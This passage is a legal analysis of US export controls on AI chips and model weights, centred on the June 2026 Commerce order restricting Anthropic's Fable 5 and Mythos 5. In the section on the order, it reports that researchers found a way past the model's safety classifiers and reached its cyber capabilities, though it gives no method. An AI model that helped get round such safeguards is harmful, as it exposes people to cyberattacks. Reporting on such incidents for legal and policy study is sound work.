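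Data centers that were already providing this much access to restricted customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that a delayed license could cut a data center's revenue and reduce the value of the chips that secure its loans.

### A license for the chip, not the rental

Section 744.24, like other end-use controls, applies its license requirement to the export, reexport or in-country transfer of the hardware. It does not define remote use as an export, and the rental matters only because it is how the hardware will be used.

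Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's exclusion for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. A provider still does not need a license under section 744.24 to let a Chinese customer use ordinary servers, or advanced chips below the threshold.

BIS has its strongest legal authority when an exporter ships new chips to a data center that the exporter knows will serve Chinese companies. A controlled item crosses a border, and ECRA plainly gives BIS power over that shipment.

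BIS has a harder case to make when the chips are already abroad and the operator signs up a new Chinese customer, since no chip moves or changes owner. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use within one foreign country. An operator could argue that its chips still run customers' programs, as before, and that only the customer has changed. Jones Day writes that the United States now requires licenses "based on services provided through the use of items". That is close to the power the Remote Access Security Act would grant.

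The 90-day deadline has the least obvious legal basis. An operator that has served the same Chinese customer since 2025 has not shipped anything or changed its use of the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the required license would lift. According to Morrison Foerster, operators that fail to get the license "face future export restrictions", so the practical threat may be to their next order of chips. That could be enough to make a data center comply if it needs to replace its equipment every few years.

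National Law Review notes that section 744.24 also does not cover chips installed in data centers in the United States, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the control, although other rules might apply if the customer were on the Entity List or working for the Chinese military. A statutory power over remote access would not depend on whether the chip had left the country.

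### Did the 2023 rule already cover rentals?

Section 744.23(a)(3), which contains the 2023 headquarters test, requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Many companies took this to cover only chips that such an entity would receive. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS wrote that the control "is not, and has never been" limited in that way. The claim about the past is the most disputed in the rule.

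BIS reads "for" to include "on behalf of". An export therefore needed a license if a Chinese company was the direct or indirect purchaser, or the exclusive or primary remote user of the data center. BIS defines "primary" as more than 50 percent of total computing capacity.

The 50 percent test and the new threshold produce different results. In the following examples, one Chinese company rents H100s in a Malaysian data center, and the exporter knew of the plan.

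| H100s in the data center | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | Aggregate TPP | License under 744.24 | License under BIS's reading of 744.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 47.4 million | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 500 | 300 | 60% | 4.7 million | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 500 | 10% | 7.9 million | No | No |

A small operator with one large Chinese customer could therefore be far below the new threshold and still violate the older control. It could have been violating that control since 2023 without knowing it. BIS says companies in that position "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

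BIS has a reasonable textual argument for some arrangements. If a Chinese company pays a Malaysian firm to buy chips and reserves all of them for its own use, it is natural to say the firm bought them for the Chinese company. The argument is weaker if a data center bought chips to rent to anyone and later found that one Chinese customer was using 51 percent of them. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing, and the words "for an entity" do not suggest a 50 percent threshold.

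BIS's own conduct also counts against it. Its opinions treated cloud computing as a service, its May 2025 statement described training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of other violations, and it supported a bill that would give it power over remote access. In 2026 it told bona fide data center operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS could reply that this assurance covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR.

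Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable", and National Law Review objects that BIS is applying its reading retroactively. A company facing a penalty could cite *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), in which the Supreme Court said judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rules if that reading unfairly surprises the people it regulates. Without that deference, BIS would have to persuade a court that its reading was the best one.

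Few operators will want to test this. An operator that applies for a license before the February deadline will have to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. If one of those customers uses most of the operator's capacity, the application may reveal what BIS considers a violation dating back years. If the operator does not apply, it must give up those customers or risk losing access to American chips.

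## Model weights as a controlled item

Model weights fit into export law more easily than rented chips, because a customer who rents chips never receives an item. Weights are a file that someone can hold, copy and send. Each transfer has a sender, a recipient and a destination, which BIS needs to know before it grants or refuses a license. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export control authority.

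Weights are the hardest part of a model to replace. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or rivals can work them out, which may be much easier than training new weights. The document is the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, which created the first list entry for weights, ECCN 4E091. The rule required a license for every country, including allies, because a thief who obtains one copy can immediately send it anywhere.

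### The 10^26 threshold

ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie, BIS chose the amount of computing used in training as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

Developers usually estimate that amount with a short formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

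Parameters are the numbers in the weights, and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed the threshold.

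The threshold could also rise. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, includes a note that exempts a closed model if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that published model would take 3 × 10^26 operations, closed weights trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be controlled, since restricting their export would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

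The word "needed" made this hard to apply because training methods keep improving. An efficient developer might publish a model as good as the closed ones after using only 5 × 10^25 operations to train it. If that was the number needed, the threshold would stay at 10^26, and BIS would still control closed weights no better than the published ones. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* suggests that the comparison could be very difficult for exporters. Exporters could make it themselves using official guidance or ask BIS to classify the model.

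### Training compute and danger

A threshold based on operations is practical because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, and nobody has to test whether the model can help build a weapon. But the number is becoming a less reliable measure of what a model can do.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. In January 2025 the company released R1, a version of V3 further trained in step-by-step reasoning, and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. DeepSeek later put the cost of that further training at about $294,000. Models like R1 also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, and the formula for training operations does not include that computation.

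Specialized models can be smaller still. To explain the risks, BIS gave the example of a model trained on chemical or biological data that helps non-experts make weapons. Training Evo 2, a 40-billion-parameter DNA model released in 2025, on 9.3 trillion DNA letters took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data to reduce the risk of misuse. A similar model trained on those viruses, with its weights kept private, would have been far below the threshold.

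Safeguards matter too. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026 after researchers reportedly found a way around a model's guardrails and reached its full cyber capabilities. The discovery didn't change the model's training compute. That month's executive order on voluntary reviews also defined a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities rather than by a compute threshold.

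### Who could have received the weights

Under 4E091, a recipient's access to model weights depended mainly on where it was headquartered. The rule listed 18 foreign countries and territories, among them Germany, Japan and Taiwan. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications if the recipient or its parent was headquartered elsewhere. Poland and Portugal were not on the list, although both are NATO members.

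Under a license exception named Artificial Intelligence Authorization, American companies and companies from the listed places could receive weights without a license anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries if they stored them in a sufficiently secure facility.

| Recipient | Treatment under 4E091 |
|---|---|
| A German company, storing the weights in Germany or Brazil | No license if the facility met the security standards |
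| A Brazilian company, storing them in Brazil or Germany | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese citizen who is a permanent employee of a US developer in California | No license for the deemed export |
| A person in Brazil using a hosted model | No new restriction |

The security standards required the weights to be stored on machines that no other organization used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave through each connection. If a connection was fast enough to transfer all the weights out within six months, users could reach the weights only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second.

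Rozenshtein objects that because most users of a hosted model never receive the file, a control on weights mainly affects the developer's own foreign staff, including researchers who may be needed to fix the problem that worries the government. BIS avoided this effect on staff by exempting deemed exports to permanent employees of companies from the listed countries.

BIS also chose not to restrict hosted models. It reasoned that if it controlled where weights and large groups of chips were, people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models over the internet. Seventeen months later, in its letter to Anthropic, Commerce demanded a license for the same kind of use.

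### Weights made abroad

A new foreign direct product rule covered weights trained outside the United States. It treated a data center as a kind of factory. If the data center's advanced chips were subject to the EAR, any weights above the threshold that it produced were too.

If an Indian company had trained such a model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, the weights would have been subject to the EAR because the chips were. The company would have needed a US license to send the weights to a partner in Singapore, or even to another Indian company, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. Fine-tuning the model or compressing the file would not have ended the control.

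This claimed broad authority over foreign companies' work, and it would have been hard to enforce because a weights file does not show which chips produced it. BIS would have needed company records or a witness.

### What is left after the repeal

Developers never had to comply with 4E091 because BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before the compliance date. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office, but 4E091 was still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. That letter relied on other powers.

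Holland & Knight notes that the rule of November 19, 2026 removed the entry, along with the license exception and the foreign direct product rule for weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of the separate foreign direct product rule for chips. The Indian company's chips are therefore still subject to the EAR, but training weights on those chips no longer by itself makes the weights subject to the EAR.

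Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR if they count as technology or software. Without their own entry on the Commerce Control List, they would normally be classified as EAR99 and need no license for most destinations. An American developer could then send its best model's weights to an ordinary company in Shenzhen without a license, though it would need one to send that company a single H100. The Entity List, an end-use control or an is-informed letter could impose a license requirement on the weights.

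Another entry on the list might still cover some weights. Many entries control the technology "required" to develop or produce a listed item, which the EAR limits to information peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled features. The weights of a model built to design advanced chips might meet that definition, but those of a general-purpose model with some knowledge of chip design are unlikely to. If a company trained a model on controlled blueprints and the model could reproduce them, sending its weights abroad could also release the blueprints.

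Whether weights count as technology is itself unsettled. The AI Diffusion Rule described AI models as "software programs" but put their weights in the E group of the list, which is for technology. Mayer Brown points out that the rule did not say whether models themselves are technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word was there by 1996, long before today's AI models existed. The entry for weights, 4E091, was BIS's clearest published statement that they belong in the technology group, and it is now gone.

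### Published weights

None of these controls apply to open-weight models, because weights on an open website count as published under section 734.7 of the EAR. Published weights are generally not subject to the EAR, so end-use controls and is-informed letters that cover only items subject to the EAR do not apply to them either.

The exclusion applies only once the weights are published. A developer that emails unpublished weights to a tester in India a week before the public release has made an export. Once the weights are online, anyone can send them to India without involving BIS.

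Some models described as open may not meet the definition of "published" in section 734.7. A license that forbids users to share the weights conflicts with that definition, and so does releasing the weights only to people the developer approves. Restrictions on how people may use the weights are less of a problem, because the definition depends on whether people can share them.

The AI Diffusion Rule kept this exclusion and stated that its conditions for data centers did not prevent intentional publication. Oddly, BIS would probably have refused a license to send closed weights to one company in Brazil, but the developer could have posted the same weights for everyone, including the Chinese military. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this to restricting access to a factory while its blueprints are online.

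The comparison is fair, but 4E091 would still have had some effect on developers that spend heavily on training. They already have a strong commercial reason to keep their weights private, and the control would have made it harder for them to sell or store those weights in risky places. It could not have stopped developers that wanted to give their weights away.

### A temporary listing

BIS could bring back a control on weights without waiting for a permanent entry. In 2012 it created the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that no existing entry covers. The Y stands for a letter from A to E that marks the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

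The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) describes the procedure. Commerce must find that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify control. The Defense and State Departments must agree. BIS can then publish the listing with immediate effect, and exporters need a license for every country except Canada. The only license exception at the time was for certain US government transactions.

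A listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it for a second and a third year if the United States has proposed a matching control to other countries, usually through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate their export controls. After that, BIS can extend it further only if the head of BIS determines that doing so is in the national interest. If BIS neither extends the listing nor moves the item to a regular entry, the item becomes EAR99.

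BIS used the procedure for AI in January 2020, when it listed software for training neural networks to recognize objects in satellite images and similar data. The software had to meet all four parts of a description:

- It let the user pick out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, through a graphical interface.
- It adjusted those examples for differences in size, color and rotation.
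- It trained a neural network to detect the object.
- It used the trained network to find the object in images by matching its rotation pattern.

A program that did the same work without a graphical interface fell outside the control. The entry covered the software that trained the network but did not mention the resulting weights.

The United States proposed the control to Wassenaar within the first year, but the pandemic kept the group from meeting formally in 2020 and limited its discussions in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the listing twice, the second time to January 6, 2023 (*Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022). It could do so because the United States had made a proposal, even though other countries had not accepted it. This would matter for model weights because Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block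 a proposal to control them.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Unlike a letter to one company, a 0Y521 listing would be public, would require other departments to agree and would expire unless BIS renewed it. It could still be very narrow, since BIS may describe an item by its model number. But if BIS listed weights as technology, it would probably need to include an exemption for foreign employees, as 4E091 does. Otherwise a British researcher in California might need a license to work on her employer's model. The listing would still not cover published weights.

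### Military models

The State Department controls weapons and military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). ITAR covers items described on the US Munitions List, often because they were specially designed for military use. The weights of a model trained to guide a missile could qualify as software or technical data for a weapon.

ITAR is a poor fit for general-purpose models. Under its rules, the intended use of an item after export does not by itself decide whether ITAR applies, so a military purchase alone would not bring a commercial model under its controls. The State Department can add an unlisted item to a catch-all category, and the law bars courts from reviewing its decision to designate something as a defense article. The department would still have trouble justifying that designation for a model used mostly to write emails and software.

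ITAR is stricter than the EAR for a model that does belong there. It generally bars exports to China. It counts every citizenship a person has ever held in a deemed export, so the Iranian-born engineer whom BIS treats as Canadian would also count as Iranian. ITAR also requires approval for defense services, which include helping foreigners use a weapon. A developer that let a foreign army use a hosted targeting model might therefore need approval even if the weights never left the United States.

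## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

Commerce's letter to Anthropic on June 12, 2026 was the first use of export controls to limit access to an AI model, according to Rozenshtein. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was legal.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, the program it had started in April for the earlier Mythos Preview.

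Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as News Times quotes it. The restriction included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no reasons and set no end date.

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

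Anthropic engineers met Commerce officials on June 15. Lawyers outside the government had to guess which law Commerce was using until Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In a June 18 letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether he had asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily before he issued the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on June 23.

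Lutnick partly relented on June 26 in a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of organizations, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list covered more than 100 US institutions, both companies and government agencies. According to Axios, Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

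The second letter left the license requirement for Fable 5 in place. For four days, a British researcher at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 without a license but needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. Commerce probably made this distinction because it could vet a list of organizations but not the general public.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

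### What was the danger?

The government did not publish its evidence, so its account comes mostly from remarks by current and former officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. A senior official also accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

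Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious. On the night of the order, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the software flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic added that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

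Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it also had some outside support. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own AI testing office, found its safeguards extremely strong before and after the repair.

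The two accounts are partly compatible, because the researchers may have found a real gap in the safeguards without obtaining anything new. The safeguards were on a model that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

How much the gap matters depends on what the government is trying to prevent. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere. Under a capability-based approach, it restricts any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available.

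Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defense under the incremental-risk approach but almost irrelevant under the capability-based one. Hoefer takes the capability-based approach seriously because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But he adds that nearly every leading model has some ability that officials could call sensitive. If Commerce was using that approach, it should have been writing to other developers too, and Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to.

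Some reports suggested a different worry, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Hoefer warns that the claim came from a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it. Semafor separately reported American concern that some partners given Mythos, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China.

Fear of China would explain two features of the order that the gap in Fable 5's safeguards does not. The order was directed only at foreigners, although an American criminal could exploit the gap as easily as a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had access to the model's cyber capabilities with Anthropic's permission. But the public evidence for the China explanation is thin.

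### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown reports that Commerce cited two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR concerns foreign military-intelligence services, and Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA concerns new technologies essential to national security. The order was broader than either provision appears to be.

| | Section 744.22(b) | Section 4817(b)(1) | June 12 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Technology identified through an interagency process | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
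| Countries | Ten countries, plus their listed agencies anywhere | No fixed list, but at least those under a US embargo, including an arms embargo | All |
| Recipients | Military-intelligence services | Commerce must consider likely users and uses | Every foreign person |

Both provisions apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Commerce therefore also had to show that the models were items it could control, and that letting a foreigner use them was one of those acts.

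### Is a model "technology"?

ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item. A blueprint, for example, is technology because someone can build a machine from it. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce never named the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary to develop, produce or use.

The best candidate is software for attacking computers, since some of it is on the Commerce Control List. A model that can write such software contains, in some sense, the information for producing it. But that information may not meet the demanding standard of being "necessary", because people wrote attack software long before language models existed and, if Anthropic's tests are right, other models could do what alarmed the government.

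Commerce could reply that few blueprints would pass such a strict test, because engineers can usually find another way to build a machine. On this view, information is technology if people use it to make an item, even if they could have made the item without it. That seems a more sensible reading, but it would make a general-purpose model technology for engines, vaccines, chips and thousands of other things. Mayer Brown adds that the EAR use "required" where the statute has "necessary". "Required" is the narrower test, and a model that also drafts contracts and corrects homework is unlikely to meet it.

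Commerce does not need to win this argument under section 744.22, which covers any item subject to the EAR, including software. An unpublished model on an American server is very likely such an item. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could invoke the exclusion for published software, but that defense looks weak because Fable 5's users could not download the model or pass it on.

The difference between technology and software also affects which other rules apply. Section 4817 applies only to technology, and Commerce could not use the deemed-export rule to keep a model from a Canadian in California if the model counts as object code.

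### Is answering a question an export?

When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract, Anthropic sends only the answer across the border, not the model. Commerce therefore has to argue that letting the customer use the model counts as releasing it.

In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that an inspection must "actually reveal" technology or source code to count as a release. Someone who walks past a machine has not necessarily learned how to build it. BIS added that "theoretical or potential access to technology or software" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Some companies wanted the regulation to state this more explicitly, but BIS thought it was already clear.

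In the same document, BIS wrote that the EAR "do not control services as such", apart from two narrow exceptions. Its three opinions on cloud computing take the same approach, and the Remote Access Security Act would matter much less if BIS already had power over remote use.

Commerce's best answer is that hosted models differ from anything BIS was considering in 2016. A person who logs in to a hosted model can use its abilities immediately, while a person who visits a factory does not leave able to make its products. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

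This is a good reason for Congress or BIS to write a new rule, but not for reading the existing one differently. Whether something counts as a release depends on what the foreigner learns about the technology, not on how useful the service is to them. A user of Fable 5 sees what the model can do but not how it works.

Commerce had a much stronger argument for restricting some of Anthropic's own employees than for restricting customers, because a foreign researcher who works directly with the weights receives what Commerce wanted to control. But Commerce exempted those employees for Mythos 5 on June 26, and much of what it continued to restrict was ordinary use by customers.

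### Copying a model through its answers

According to Harvard Law Review, Commerce would likely defend the order by pointing to distillation. In distillation, someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model acquires some of the old one's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Commerce could argue that this makes access to a model equivalent to a release of its technology.

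Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss the risk, because it has often warned that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have taken capabilities from its models in this way.

But the EAR already exclude the object code of ordinary software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled programmer can often work backward from it, slowly and with difficulty, to something like the original source code. The Harvard Law Review argues that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make access to object code a release, it should not make access to a model a release either.

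Another passage in the 2016 rule helps Anthropic. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that when someone uses a password to take controlled technology out of a database, that person causes the release, not the person who stored the technology there. By the same reasoning, a company that secretly distills a model would be responsible for the release, rather than the model's developer.

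This comparison has limits, because the owner of a hacked database does not choose to give the hacker anything, whereas a developer's system answers every question a distiller sends. BIS also said that someone who conspires with the person taking the technology can be liable. If a developer knew that a Chinese laboratory was copying its model and kept selling it access, Commerce would have a much better case.

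The risk of distillation would support a narrower order than the one Anthropic received. Distillation requires a great many queries, so a translator in Lisbon who asks for help with ten sentences is not meaningfully copying the model. The order treated such a translator the same as a Chinese laboratory. Commerce could instead have required a license only for foreign customers above a certain volume of use or for those linked to AI developers in China.

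### Can an answer be controlled technology?

Rozenshtein, who considers the order's legal framework at least plausible, offers a stronger argument, suggesting that individual answers may be technology. The argument does not depend on whether a user ever receives the model, because the user certainly receives the answer.

If an engineer in Shanghai asks a model how to fix a fault in a controlled chip-making machine, and the reply contains unpublished details of how the machine works, the developer has sent technical information to China. An American consultant who emailed the same details might need a license, and there is no obvious reason for the law to be more lenient because a model generated the reply.

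The argument is strongest when a model finds something new. Much of the information in a model's answers comes from public sources, and published information is outside the EAR. But a flaw that a model finds in a widely used program may have been unknown until then. If the model also explains how to exploit the flaw, the answer might count as new information for making an attack tool.

This could justify controls on some answers, but Commerce restricted the models themselves. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that Commerce did not mention individual outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. The essay also argues that a user has at most potential access to answers a model has not yet written, which again raises the question of whether anything has been released.

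Commerce could defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that if Anthropic could not reliably block dangerous answers, the only safe course was to block all answers. As Rozenshtein says, that defense depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, and the two sides disagreed about that. A complete ban would also be unusually strict. BIS does not forbid an American consultant to send any email abroad just because one of her emails might contain controlled information.

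The theory would also affect other developers, because if an answer can be an export, every company that offers a hosted model to foreigners must already keep controlled technology out of its answers, whether or not it has received a letter. Khawam and Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, object that export law was designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A hosted model, by contrast, may answer millions of questions from people its developer cannot identify, and the developer does not know in advance what the model will write.

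### A license for every foreigner

Section 744.22 has a much narrower purpose than the order. Under the text as of February 2025, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, BIS may tell a company that it needs a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by or diverted to the military-intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela.

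Even in those countries, the section covers only military-intelligence end users and end uses. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use is work on weapons and certain other military items, such as developing, operating or repairing them, in support of one of those organizations.

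Commerce's best argument rests on the word "diversion". A GRU officer would probably open an account through an intermediary, such as a company in Dubai or a student in Berlin, and Anthropic would not know. Commerce could therefore conclude that every foreign account carried some risk of diversion. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

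This reasoning would apply to almost anything. A laptop sold in Berlin could also end up with the GRU. If that possibility is enough, BIS could use section 744.22 to require licenses for laptops everywhere. The list of countries would then no longer limit its power. The order also did not cover American students, whom the officer could recruit just as easily. Mayer Brown calls the use of this section against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent".

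The section refers to specific exports, and an order covering every possible foreign recipient of a product is hard to describe as specific. Commerce might say that the order was specific because it named two models, but naming models specifies products, not exports.

The choice of section 744.22 also meant that BIS would review license applications with a presumption of denial. That makes sense for a foreign spy agency, but a Canadian programmer who wanted to use Fable 5 would have faced the same presumption.

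BIS could have used a more precise rule. In January 2021, along with its new military-intelligence controls, it restricted certain activities by Americans in connection with military-intelligence services. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* explains that these restrictions apply even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. An order telling Anthropic not to help the GRU or its fronts might therefore have avoided the argument about whether remote use is an export.

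But such an order would not have taken Fable 5 off the market. If Sacks is right that officials first asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, they wanted something closer to a product recall. ECRA gives Commerce no general power to recall a product from American users. Commerce could get that result only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreigners.

### Technology that nobody had identified

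Section 4817 looks more promising for Commerce at first. The U.S. Code requires the department to set controls on "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a), including through interim controls". Congress gave "informing a person that a license is required for export" as an example of an interim control, and an is-informed letter does exactly that.

But Commerce can use the letter only for technology that has been "identified". Under subsection (a), the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and other agencies use a regular process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading abroad. The process must also include "a notice and comment period".

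Commerce has not shown publicly that this process identified Fable 5, Mythos 5 or any category of models that includes them. In 2018, BIS asked for comments on how to identify emerging technologies and listed artificial intelligence among the possibilities. That broad request is weak support for an order against two models that did not exist at the time. The four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, why he thought he could skip it.

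Commerce could argue that an interim control is supposed to come before public comment, because the power would be useless in an emergency if officials had to finish a comment period before sending a letter. The law also describes the process as "ongoing", which may suggest that Congress did not expect agencies to hold a separate consultation on each new product.

That argument is reasonable, but the statute's wording is against it. Interim controls are one way Commerce may restrict technology that the agencies have already identified. They would still be useful under this reading, because BIS can take months or years after an identification to write a permanent list entry, and a letter could restrict the technology in the meantime. Congress could have allowed interim controls on technology that the agencies were still considering, but it did not.

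The order also fits badly with other parts of section 4817. When Commerce decides how strict a control should be, it must consider which countries already face export restrictions, who will use the technology, and for what. It is difficult to see how the department did this when it imposed the same requirement on Canada and Russia. Congress also said that Commerce need not require a license for the sale of a finished item that a company generally makes available to its customers. Commerce may still require one, but the provision suggests that Congress was not mainly worried about ordinary commercial products.

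Section 4817, the power Commerce chose for the order, has a firm limit that critics of the order have partly overlooked. It bars Commerce from using that power to control technology described in the part of American sanctions law that contains the Berman Amendment, which protects the exchange of "informational materials" such as books and films. Harvard Law Review describes this protection as a limit that the EAR lack. But by choosing section 4817, Commerce made it easier for an opponent to argue that a model or its answers are protected information.

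No court has decided whether they are. The argument seems stronger for a model's answers, which are often ordinary text, than for the model itself.

The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce was relying on section 4813(a)(15), which allows it to tell individual companies that they need a license. That provision could support using a letter, but Commerce would probably still have to show that it has the power to control the transaction.

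### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It publicly called the government's action a misunderstanding, and its later statements were conciliatory. It had reason to be careful. News Times reports that it had confidentially filed to go public only weeks earlier, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion. A lawsuit could have taken far longer than the negotiations, and Commerce could restore access whenever it chose.

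Legion, a small American company that builds software for lawyers, asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. Some of the company's programmers were Canadians working in Canada. According to Business Standard, Legion said it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously" and called the damage "existential".

Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under ECRA, and that neither the statute nor BIS's own definition of an export supported treating access to a hosted model as a release. It also raised the argument about informational materials. These were good claims, but Legion's position was complicated because the order directly restricted access for its Canadian programmers, while its American employees lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

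The case ended before a judge could decide any of this. Sawicki (2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after the government withdrew the order. Legion had what it wanted in practice, since Fable 5 was available again. But if Commerce issued a similar order, another customer would have to make the same arguments from the beginning.

### What the lifting settled

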